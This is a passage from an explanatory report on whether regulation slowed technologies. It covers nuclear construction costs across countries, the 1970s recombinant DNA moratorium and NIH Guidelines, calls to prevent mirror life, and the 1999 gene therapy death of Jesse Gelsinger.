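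The French data also omit some costs. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) says that the Cour des Comptes, the national audit office that produced the data, left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs. Adding these raises the overnight total from €73 billion to €83 billion, and the €23 billion of interest that the utility reported brings the total to €106 billion. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler also believe that the auditors' method understates how fast costs rose. But a 14% correction to the overnight total affects the trend only if the missing costs fell mostly on later plants, and it is too small to make the French cost record match the American one.

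South Korea matters more to the argument because it was the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell in the modern era. Its figures came from the national nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the paper gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places, and they suspect that some of the costs are estimates for unfinished plants. The Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, offers the cost data for download with its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which lets others check the calculations but doesn't replace an audit.

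Both the early American data and the learning rates in the table's first column include demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s. These produced at most a couple of hundred megawatts, compared with about 1,000 for later reactors, so their falling costs are a poor guide to what utilities should have expected after 1970.

Gilbert and colleagues add that more than 97% of the 180 reactors in their own sample went over budget. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 13% for coal, gas and other thermal plants. Overruns are a serious problem for investors, but they only compare a plant's final cost with its own budget. If utilities always budgeted half of what a reactor costs, every plant would have a 100% overrun even if costs never rose from one plant to the next.

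In *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (Reimers, 2016), Lovering accepts that costs rose in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. So her critics are right that increases were normal after about 1970, but their replies don't overturn her finding that the American increase was unusually steep. Her broader conclusion, that reactors don't inherently become more expensive, was less well supported in 2016 because it depended heavily on South Korea.

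### France, South Korea and China

After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government decided to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. It announced this programme, the Messmer plan, without public or parliamentary debate. AI Impacts notes that protesters had much less success than in other countries. A single national utility, EDF, then built reactors in series to standard designs. Nuclear power came to supply about 70% of French electricity.

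Liu's data show that French costs stayed stable within each design and rose when EDF switched to a new one. In the United States, costs rose even among plants with the same standard design. The French record suggests that building the same reactor again does not have to cost more, although the auditors published costs only for pairs of reactors, which may hide some variation. It also shows that costs can rise largely for reasons other than regulation. French engineers wanted to improve on the Westinghouse technology they had imported, and their larger, more complicated reactors were more expensive to build.

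Standard designs also made it cheaper to respond to accidents. Lovering told Reimers that after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the French could develop a small set of safety fixes and apply them at every plant. After Three Mile Island, American utilities had to improvise fixes plant by plant.

But France has not kept its early advantage. It now plans six new reactors, and Mondaq's *EU Nuclear* puts the cost of building them at €72.8 billion. That is close to the auditors' figure for the whole older fleet, though the two figures use euros of different years.

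South Korea skipped the demonstration stage by importing large foreign reactors, and developed its own design later. One company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, designs, builds, owns and operates the plants. By Lovering's figures, costs fell by half between the first reactor in 1971 and the most recent ones. But Gilbert and colleagues point out that the recent plants still cost about $2,000/kW, while reactors begun around the world in the 1970s typically cost $1,000–2,000/kW. South Korea reduced its high initial costs, but did not make reactors cheaper than ever before.

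South Korea planned to get 60% of its electricity from nuclear power, but the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 and a scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013 stalled the plan, and nuclear's share stayed at about 30%. Given the scandal, suppliers may have saved money by evading the kind of quality checks that made American components so expensive, but there is no estimate of how much this lowered the cost of a plant.

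Construction costs also fell in China. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. A Chinese reactor usually takes five or six years to build, whereas French and American ones take roughly twice as long.

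Liu collected the Chinese costs from news reports, statistical yearbooks, interviews and environmental assessments, then removed interest by assuming a rate of 3.5%. He had no audited accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain. He tried to use final costs instead of budgets, which matters for plants such as Taishan, where the final cost was 70% above the initial figure.

He attributes most of the fall in costs to Chinese firms replacing foreign suppliers. Some Chinese components cost half as much as imports, and plants with a higher share of domestic content were cheaper. Because that share grew over time, other gradual changes may explain part of the pattern. Experience building reactors helped surprisingly little. Firms became faster at structural work but slower at installing equipment, and the second reactor at a site took about as long as the first. The same Chinese design costs about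 $2,000/kW in China and twice as much in Pakistan, so the design alone doesn't explain the low cost.

The United States could not have made the same saving in the 1970s, because it already had its own suppliers. The period after Chinese costs fell is a more useful comparison. China went on to build dozens of reactors without costs climbing again, which is hard to explain if reactors inevitably become more expensive.

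### Looser rules or more stable ones

None of these studies measures how strict each country's safety rules were, so France, South Korea and China may have built cheaply because their rules were looser. But all three adopted the ALARA principle on radiation doses, as the United States did, and France and China added safety features after major accidents. After Fukushima, China introduced new designs with better safety systems. The first reactors of each new design were slow and expensive to build, but builders could then repeat a design that already met the higher standard. American utilities more often had to change plants that were already partly built.

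Liu and his co-authors credit China's centralised government with keeping the rules stable and coordinating standard designs. This is plausible, but they tested it much less directly than they tested the effect of domestic suppliers. Chinese companies also had cheap state loans, stable electricity prices and growing demand. The Breakthrough Institute lists stable regulation as one likely cause of low costs, alongside standard designs, a single developer and several reactors on each site. France, South Korea and China had most of these at once, and three countries are too few to separate their effects.

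Stable rules seem to explain the difference better than loose rules do. French officials could settle on a plan and repeat it, but this was partly because citizens had few ways to challenge it. In the United States, courts and public hearings gave opponents more influence and also made the requirements harder to predict.

### Bans in Italy and Germany

Italy had four reactors when the Chernobyl disaster led to a referendum in 1987. Between 70% and 80% of voters backed the antinuclear side on each of three questions, and all four reactors had closed by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after Fukushima. Italy continued to use nuclear electricity imported from its neighbours.

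Parliament has begun to reverse the ban. The Senate gave final approval to a nuclear law on 23 September 2026 by 81 votes to 51, as the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, sites and waste, but doesn't authorise any reactors. The day after the vote, it still needed the president's signature and official publication, as Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) notes. The energy minister expects the first plants around 2033–34, according to myportal.gr's *Η Ιταλία επιστρέφει στην πυρηνική ενέργεια*. That looks optimistic, since Italy has no permanent store for its old radioactive waste and the small modular reactors it favours are still unproven.

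Germany closed its reactors more gradually. It had started no new ones since 1982, which AI Impacts attributes to rising regulatory costs, though these were less severe than in the United States. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided around the turn of the century to phase out the existing plants. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then changed course after Fukushima and set a deadline of 2022. The last plants closed in April 2023, after a short delay caused by the war in Ukraine.

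In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data to estimate the effects of Germany closing more than half of its nuclear capacity after 2011. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In their view, the closures could seem worth this price only to someone who greatly exaggerated how likely or how damaging an accident would be.

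Jarvis and colleagues had given a higher figure, about $12 billion a year, in a 2019 working paper. AI Impacts cites their annual estimates of $1.6 billion in extra operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 additional deaths, against $0.2 billion saved on nuclear waste and accident risk. If the total was $12 billion, the deaths accounted for about $8.6 billion, or nearly $8 million each, so the total depends heavily on the value economists place on a life. Even so, the estimate rests on a much firmer counterfactual than most estimates of what nuclear rules cost, because the plants already existed and the researchers knew when they had closed.

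Germany, unlike Italy, has not changed its law. Chancellor Friedrich Merz calls the nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake, but the parties have not agreed to restart any large reactors, according to Newstream's *Jádro je mrtvé, ať žije jaderná fúze*. Former plant managers told the government in June that a restart was technically feasible, World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reported. Economy ministry experts doubt that small reactors are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). Patrick Graichen, a senior official in that ministry during the final closures, now concedes that the plants could have kept producing fairly cheap electricity after 2023, Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026) reports.

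The bans in Italy and Germany closed working plants, whereas American licensing mostly prevented new ones and let existing plants keep running. A ban therefore took away electricity a country already had, and its effect was obvious almost at once. But the German ban can't explain why Germany started building no new reactors after 1982, nearly two decades before any German government decided on a phase-out.

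### Lang's estimate of the benefits forgone

Lang also estimated what the world lost when nuclear power became more expensive. He assumed that costs had kept falling at their early rates until 2015, and considered two paths for construction. If the world had kept adding 30 GW a year, its average for 1984–86, it would have had 1,096 GW of nuclear capacity in 2015 instead of 383 GW. If construction had kept accelerating as it did between 1960 and 1976, capacity would have reached 2,366 GW. By replacing coal and gas, the extra reactors would have prevented 4.2 million deaths and 69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on the slower path, and 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes on the faster one.

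These figures do not measure the cost of regulation. Lang says he did not investigate why costs began to rise, and even under lighter rules, growth in electricity demand would still have slowed and building sites would still have been badly managed.

For the United States, the projection also extends a trend from about 1954–67 by another 48 years. A forecast that far ahead has a typical error about 14 times that of a one-year forecast, according to the formula Lafond and colleagues derived for simple cost trends. The early trend was itself unreliable because it includes small demonstration reactors and then plants that vendors sold at fixed prices, which may not have covered construction costs.

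Lang's projected cost for American reactors seems implausibly low. Even with no extra construction, he projects $349/kW in 2015, about a tenth of the actual figure. AI Impacts lists gas plants at $700–1,250/kW, so a reactor with its containment building and back-up safety systems would have cost half as much as the cheapest gas plant. His death toll also depends heavily on the assumed death rate from coal. Lang uses 60 deaths per terawatt-hour, while AI Impacts uses 25. At the lower rate, the 4.2 million deaths on his slower path become about 1.7 million.

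### The American slowdown in a wider market

France offers a more modest guide to what might have happened in the United States. If the twofold rise in French costs is what any country would have paid for larger and more complex reactors, then conditions particular to the United States account for the remaining factor of about five in the tenfold American rise. Changing safety rules were only one of those conditions, so five is an upper limit on their effect.

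American rules may also have slowed construction abroad. Lang notes that costs in the other countries began rising two to four years after they did in the United States, and suggests that American influence may be the reason. Foreign regulators did learn from American decisions, but builders everywhere were also moving to larger reactors at about the same time, so the delay by itself is weak evidence of American influence.

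American licensing helped slow the American nuclear industry for decades, but other countries could still build reactors, and some did so faster and more cheaply. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, yet new nuclear capacity entering service worldwide peaked in 1985. Most countries stopped building after the 1990s, but China expanded. It now has nearly half of the reactors under construction worldwide, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*. Caixin's *China's Nuclear Power Investment Hits Record in 2025* (2026) reports that China spent 161 billion yuan ($23.6 billion) on nuclear construction in 2025 and is on course to overtake the United States as the largest producer of nuclear electricity before 2030.

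## Did the recombinant DNA moratorium slow genetic engineering?

Nuclear licensing affected an industry that was already selling electricity, but genetic engineering had no products and less than two years of published results when molecular biologists agreed in July 1974 to halt some of their experiments. The halt lasted seven months, but the laboratory rules that replaced it stayed strict until the end of 1978, so most of any delay came from the rules.

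### What the scientists feared

In 1972 researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA at one particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Two pieces cut this way will join, whatever species they came from. A researcher can, for example, insert a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to one another, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copy, or clone, the frog gene as they multiply, and they may also make the protein it encodes.

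The choice of *E. coli* added to the worry because the bacterium lives in the human intestine and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance might spread from a laboratory strain to wild bacteria, and bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus might give people cancer.

The biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned the first experiment to cause alarm. His graduate student Janet Mertz began working on the virus SV40 in December 1970, according to Yi (2025), and proposed to combine its DNA with a plasmid. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object, and that by the autumn Berg had decided to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. Donald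 Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy, so he knew the events at first hand but was also defending his own decisions.

In January 1973, about 100 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to review the danger from tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans. The several million people who had received vaccine contaminated with SV40 showed no sign of a higher cancer rate, though nobody had yet followed them thoroughly. This was reassuring about SV40 itself, but it didn't settle what an artificial hybrid might do.

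### The letter and the halt

In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids and put them into bacteria. Other participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and those still there on the last morning voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to ask the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary, and *Science* printed their letter in September. In slides that NIH (2022) posted, the virologist David Baltimore recalls that the Academy was slow to respond and that Paul Berg called a few people together himself.

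Berg's group met in April 1974. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and some of them planned the very kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, as Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports. On 26 July the group published its own letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

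- Type 1: making new plasmids that could bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacteria that lacked it, or that combined resistance to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
- Type 2: linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" a third kind of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, because animal cells might contain hidden tumour virus sequences. All other work could continue. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. That condition was so vague that the halt could have lasted for years, but the group also asked for an international conference early in 1975, which in practice set a deadline. Finally, the group asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, which became the Recombinant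 DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

Scientists had no legal duty to comply, and many protested. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained in a letter to *Nature* that the statement was pompous. Yet the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for example, gave up Type 1 experiments he was already doing. The field was small, most of its leaders had signed the letter, and a scientist who violated the moratorium would have had to publish the evidence to get credit for the work.

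This agreement covered only scientists who published. Around the same time, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, which hid a biological weapons programme. Its scientists later used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from 12 countries outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for a different safeguard, breeding bacteria and plasmids too feeble to survive outside a laboratory. This safeguard gave people who wanted to resume work a reason to accept restrictions.

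On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for injuries and that government would insist on a say. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a vote just before lunch. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in the published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk. They still wanted scientists to defer cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing any culture of more than 10 litres that could make a harmful product. They expected the rules to be strictest at the start and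 to change as evidence came in. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### How the NIH Guidelines worked

NIH issued its own Guidelines in June 1976. They turned Asilomar's four levels into physical containment levels called P1 to P4, with much the same precautions.

| NIH level | Asilomar level | Main precautions |
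|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| P2 | Low | No sucking liquids up by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| P3 | Moderate | Gloves, safety cabinets for transfers, air pressure kept below that outside |
| P4 | High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all exhaust air and waste |

A second scale graded the bacteria. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12. An EK2 system had to be so weak that no more than one in 100 million of its bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA under natural conditions, and an EK3 system also needed tests in animals or people to confirm this. Stricter physical containment could make up for a hardier bacterium. Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature required only P1 and EK1, while cloning random pieces of human or monkey DNA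 required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

This second scale delayed experiments in a way that money couldn't easily fix. NIH had not certified any EK2 bacterium when it issued the Guidelines. Curtiss's group built the first one, χ1776, and NIH certified it in December 1976. Until then, even a laboratory with a P3 room couldn't start an experiment that required EK2. The new strain was also hard to grow in a flask, because of the same defects that stopped it living in the gut.

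NIH enforced these rules through grants. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on RAC, explains in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, so scientists knew they could lose their funding if they broke the rules. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised genetic treatment on two patients abroad. NIH penalised him, and for three years he found it harder to win new grants.

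Private companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the Guidelines, including the 10-litre limit, which mattered far more to a manufacturer than to a university. But Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly submitted proposals to RAC voluntarily, and by 1980 RAC was reviewing safety standards for large-scale production. The firms had good reason to cooperate, because Congress was watching and an accident would have been disastrous in court for a company that had refused to follow the rules.

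### Cambridge and Congress

Local governments could go further than NIH. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings that its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had urged. In July the council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work in the city, and it later extended the halt. A review board of local citizens, none of whom worked in the field, spent months questioning scientists and recommended in January 1977 that research resume under the NIH Guidelines with a few additions. The council passed an ordinance based on its recommendations in February.

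The Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven months, like the national one, but covered a wider range of experiments. It applied to two leading universities, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while rivals elsewhere could continue. Tom Maniatis, a Harvard biologist who was developing ways to clone mammalian genes, moved his work out of the city and eventually to the California Institute of Technology. Because his research continued, the loss to Harvard was larger than the loss to the field.

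Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. The main ones would have extended the rules to private firms, and Senator Edward Kennedy's version would have created a separate national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, helped by new evidence that the hazards were smaller than they had feared. Kennedy dropped his support for his bill in September 1977, and Congress passed none of them.

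The threat of a law probably had more effect than the bills' failure suggests. NIH and RAC could hardly loosen their rules while Congress was asking whether they were strict enough. Walters thinks the members of Congress who wanted a new agency may have slowed the revision of the Guidelines.

### The race to make human insulin

Insulin was the first big commercial goal of genetic engineering. Diabetics depended on insulin from pigs and cattle, and a bacterium with the human gene could make human insulin. Three groups competed to make it this way, and the rules affected each of them differently.

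William Rutter and Howard Goodman's group at UCSF began with rat insulin. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a member of the group, cloned the rat gene using pBR322, a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the clones, repeated the work with an approved plasmid and announced its success in May. *Science* revealed the breach that September. Because of the rule, the group lost weeks of work and suffered some embarrassment, but it was still the first to clone the rat gene.

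The rules hampered Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard more. It had already lost time to the Cambridge halt, and then it needed a P4 laboratory to clone the human insulin gene. In September 1978 the researchers took their materials to one at Porton Down, the British government's germ warfare research site. They worked there for several weeks, changing clothes and showering as the procedures required, but found at the end that their samples had been contaminated and they had cloned rat insulin DNA instead. The rules made the trip necessary and slowed every step, but the contamination could have ruined the experiment anywhere.

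The winner, Genentech, used a gene built from chemicals instead of DNA from human cells. Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, had founded the company with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976. It worked with Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, who made the genes at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. Biochemists had known the order of amino acids in insulin since the 1950s, so a chemist could work backwards to a DNA sequence that would code for it. A gene made this way couldn't contain a hidden tumour virus, and the strict containment rules for human DNA didn't apply to it.

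Genentech first tested the method on somatostatin, a hormone with only 14 amino acids, and succeeded in 1977. Insulin has two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids. The team made a gene for each, grew the chains in separate bacteria and joined them in the laboratory in August 1978. The FDA approved the insulin, which Lilly sold as Humulin, in October 1982, about five months after Lilly applied.

Riggs and Itakura were already planning to make a hormone from synthetic DNA before NIH issued the Guidelines, and Itakura's skill was in building DNA, so the rules did not push Genentech towards its method. They did give that method an extra advantage over its rivals, and they probably affected who won the race more than when it was won. Even if Gilbert had been free to work at Harvard, he probably would not have finished much before 1978, since the UCSF group had needed until 1977 to clone the easier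 rat gene.

Most of the wait for a medicine came after the laboratory success. Lilly took another four years to raise the yield, build a production process, run clinical trials and win approval.

### The evidence for relaxing the rules

Researchers had to do an experiment to find out whether it was dangerous, but the rules that came out of Asilomar most restricted the experiments most suspected of being dangerous. Fredrickson writes in his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

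Some of the evidence was available without new experiments. At Asilomar, Anderson and his colleague William Smith had already presented results showing that K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. A working group had included similar calculations in its report, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists reconsidered the question at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign genes would not turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. Fredrickson describes their reasoning as much the same as the earlier arguments. If he is right, scientists could have reached the main conclusion two years earlier by putting more bacteriologists in charge.

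In 1977 Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, who had both been at Asilomar, independently discovered that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that the cell has to edit out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to work inside *E. coli* than people had assumed in 1975.

The most direct test involved polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* under P4 conditions and gave the live bacteria to mice, by mouth and by injection. The mice did not catch the virus. The experiment covered one virus in one host species, so it couldn't rule out every hazard, but mice are extremely sensitive to polyoma, and the researchers had chosen it as close to a worst case.

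NIH published the first substantial relaxation of its guidelines in December 1978, and from early 1980 it allowed most work with K-12 at its lowest containment level. By about 1982 RAC had mostly finished the job Berg's group wanted it to do, and local committees handled the remaining oversight. RAC later began reviewing gene therapy trials.

Eighteen months passed between Falmouth and the first relaxation. Walters criticizes the Guidelines more for this delay than for their original strictness. In 1976 NIH had not set out how it would revise them, so a proposal to loosen any rule could look like an attempt to break it. By early 1979 even Singer was complaining that RAC was turning into a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary above NIH, also delayed the changes because he wanted a broader range of people on RAC before he would accept them. Broadening the committee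 took time, but it gave the relaxed rules more public support than a panel of molecular biologists could have.

### How much time was lost

Walters estimates that Asilomar and RAC together set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. He gives no calculation, and as a former member of RAC he had some reason to prefer a low figure. Even so, three years looks too high for the whole field. The halt and the strict rules together lasted about 53 months, from July 1974 to December 1978. If the field had lost 36 months, scientists would have worked at about a third of their normal speed on average. That doesn't fit a period in which they cloned the rat insulin gene, produced two human hormones in bacteria and started several companies. Two years is a more believable upper limit, since it would mean they worked at 55% of normal speed.

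Counting papers or firms cannot make the figure much more precise, because both counts would have risen steeply from almost nothing with or without rules. But the rules did not scare off investors. Genentech was founded two months before the Guidelines appeared, Biogen followed in 1978, and Genentech's share price more than doubled within about an hour of its going public in October 1980.

A lack of other tools also held the field back. Researchers could not read the sequence of a cloned gene quickly until 1977, when Gilbert and Allan Maxam in the United States and Frederick Sanger in Britain published fast methods. Chemists were still learning to make long pieces of DNA. Without any rules, scientists would have had more clones in 1976, but they could have done less with them than in 1978.

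The loss was also very uneven. Bacterial geneticists who didn't work on toxins or antibiotic resistance could carry on almost as before. Tumour virologists could not do some experiments from the letter in 1974 until the revision took effect in 1979, and researchers trying to clone mammalian genes had to compete for scarce P3 and P4 rooms. These two groups included many of the people most likely to make medically useful discoveries, so an average over the whole field understates the loss.

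Asilomar also had benefits. It led to safer laboratories at a time when many people entering the field had little training with dangerous microbes and moved cultures by sucking them up a glass tube. Berg and colleagues also hoped that the weakened hosts and new plasmids would improve the methods themselves. The plasmid pBR322 did become a standard tool for years, but this was because it was convenient, and its designers would probably have built it anyway.

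### Foresight, self-protection or needless scare

In March 1977, when the controversy was at its worst, Berg defended the letter to an American television interviewer, saying, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do" (*An Absolute Good?*, Distillations). Walters agrees, because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm.

Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the moratorium slowed promising research and was of little use unless the danger was real. MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), describes the dangers as "effectively nonexistent" and notes that experts disagree about whether scientists should have known this at the time. Grace credits the conference with safer laboratory habits and thinks it plausibly averted regulation.

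Two historians of the controversy, Sheldon Krimsky in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) and Susan Wright in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argue that the scientists defined the problem so narrowly that only they could solve it. The organisers of Asilomar left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and invited nobody to speak for laboratory technicians or the public. The conference never formally discussed an open letter from a group called Science for the People asking for wider participation. Wright makes a similar complaint about the Falmouth meeting, where specialists dealt with the risk of an epidemic but resolved less about smaller hazards to laboratory workers, and scientists then used the result to argue against any law.

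Krimsky and Wright are right about the agenda, and Biopreparat shows that weapons were a realistic topic. It is less clear whether a broader conference would have slowed the field more. It might have produced a law, which would have been harder to revise than guidelines. But it might also have produced rules that the public trusted from the start, in which case Cambridge would not have held its hearings. Victor McElheny, who covered Asilomar for the *New York Times*, thought the moratorium letter was likely to cause trouble, according to the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*. On his view, the scientists created the demand for regulation that people praise them for averting.

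Watson became the harshest critic. He came to see the moratorium as a mistake and the regulations as a waste of money and talent, and he attacked them in articles in the late 1970s. The feared accidents have never happened, which supports his view but doesn't show that he could have known this when he signed in 1974. His case against the rules of 1977 and 1978 is stronger, because most of the evidence was available by then and keeping strict rules for another eighteen months added very little safety.

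### Mirror life

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the agenda included weapons, AI and synthetic cells. Participants also discussed mirror life, which some biologists want everyone to agree never to make.

Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Enzymes and immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to detect it or break it down, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

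In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had previously hoped to make such organisms themselves. The group published a 299-page technical report with the warning and judged that creating them was at least a decade away.

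*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026 and that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists are pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. According to the Russian-language site kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone from making mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss it. The site also reports that British government advisers are less sure of the danger, because a reversed structure might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

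These calls have held back far less research so far than the 1974 letter did, because Berg's group asked colleagues to drop experiments they were about to start, whereas nobody can make a mirror cell yet. They would hold back more if governments also restricted the steps that lead towards one. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which makes them attractive as drugs, and most of the scientists calling for restraint want that work to continue. Deciding whether to restrict work on mirror ribosomes would be much harder. Ribosomes are the machines that cells use to build proteins, and a mirror version could produce such drugs cheaply but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

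## What slowed gene therapy after patients died in trials?

Gene therapy trials harmed people, whereas the experiments that Berg's group halted in 1974 never did, as far as anyone knows. A volunteer died in 1999, and several children developed leukaemia from 2002 onwards. The number of new trials a year didn't pass its 1999 peak until 2008. Regulators stopped some trials and tightened their rules in those years, but volunteers and investors also had reasons to stay away, and most of the treatments did not work.

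### How gene therapy works and who reviewed it

Many gene therapies give a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty gene. DNA rarely gets into cells unaided, so researchers carry it in with a vector, which in most trials is a virus altered to deliver the gene without causing disease. As *Progresses towards safe and efficient gene therapy vectors* explains, researchers can give the vector directly to the patient (*in vivo*), or take cells out, add the gene in a laboratory and put the cells back (*ex vivo*). The first trial, in 1989, tested only whether gene transfer was feasible, by putting a bacterial gene into immune cells from five people with skin cancer. A year later, doctors tried to treat two girls with an inherited immune deficiency.

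Two federal bodies reviewed American trials in parallel, as Lee (2006) describes in *Regulatory Overview of Conducting Gene Therapy Clinical Trials in the United States*. The FDA concentrated on how the sponsor made the product and tested it in animals, and it could stop a trial. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) examined the science and debated novel proposals in public. Its oversight covered every institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research. NIH gave up its power to approve individual trials in 1997, so by 1999 RAC could only advise. A biosafety committee at each hospital or university could delay a trial, but nobody had to tell it what RAC recommended. Some of these committees let trials begin before RAC had discussed them.

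### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs controlled his condition well. He joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania to help other patients. As *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* points out, he did not stand to benefit much himself.

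The trial tested six rising doses of an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, modified to carry a working OTC gene. According to *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*, Gelsinger received the highest dose, through the artery that supplies the liver. His immune system reacted violently within a day, and he died of multiple organ failure on 17 September 1999, four days after treatment. Another patient survived the same dose. Why their reactions differed is still unknown, according to *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors*, but a recent experiment offers a clue. When researchers mixed the modified virus with blood Gelsinger had given before treatment, the mixture made immune cells release far more of an inflammatory signal than mixtures with healthy donors' blood serum did.

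*CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two rhesus monkeys given the therapy had already died with similar liver damage. The consent form did not mention them. FDA inspectors also found that the team had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier patients. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, held shares in a company that helped fund the institute and had rights to its discoveries.

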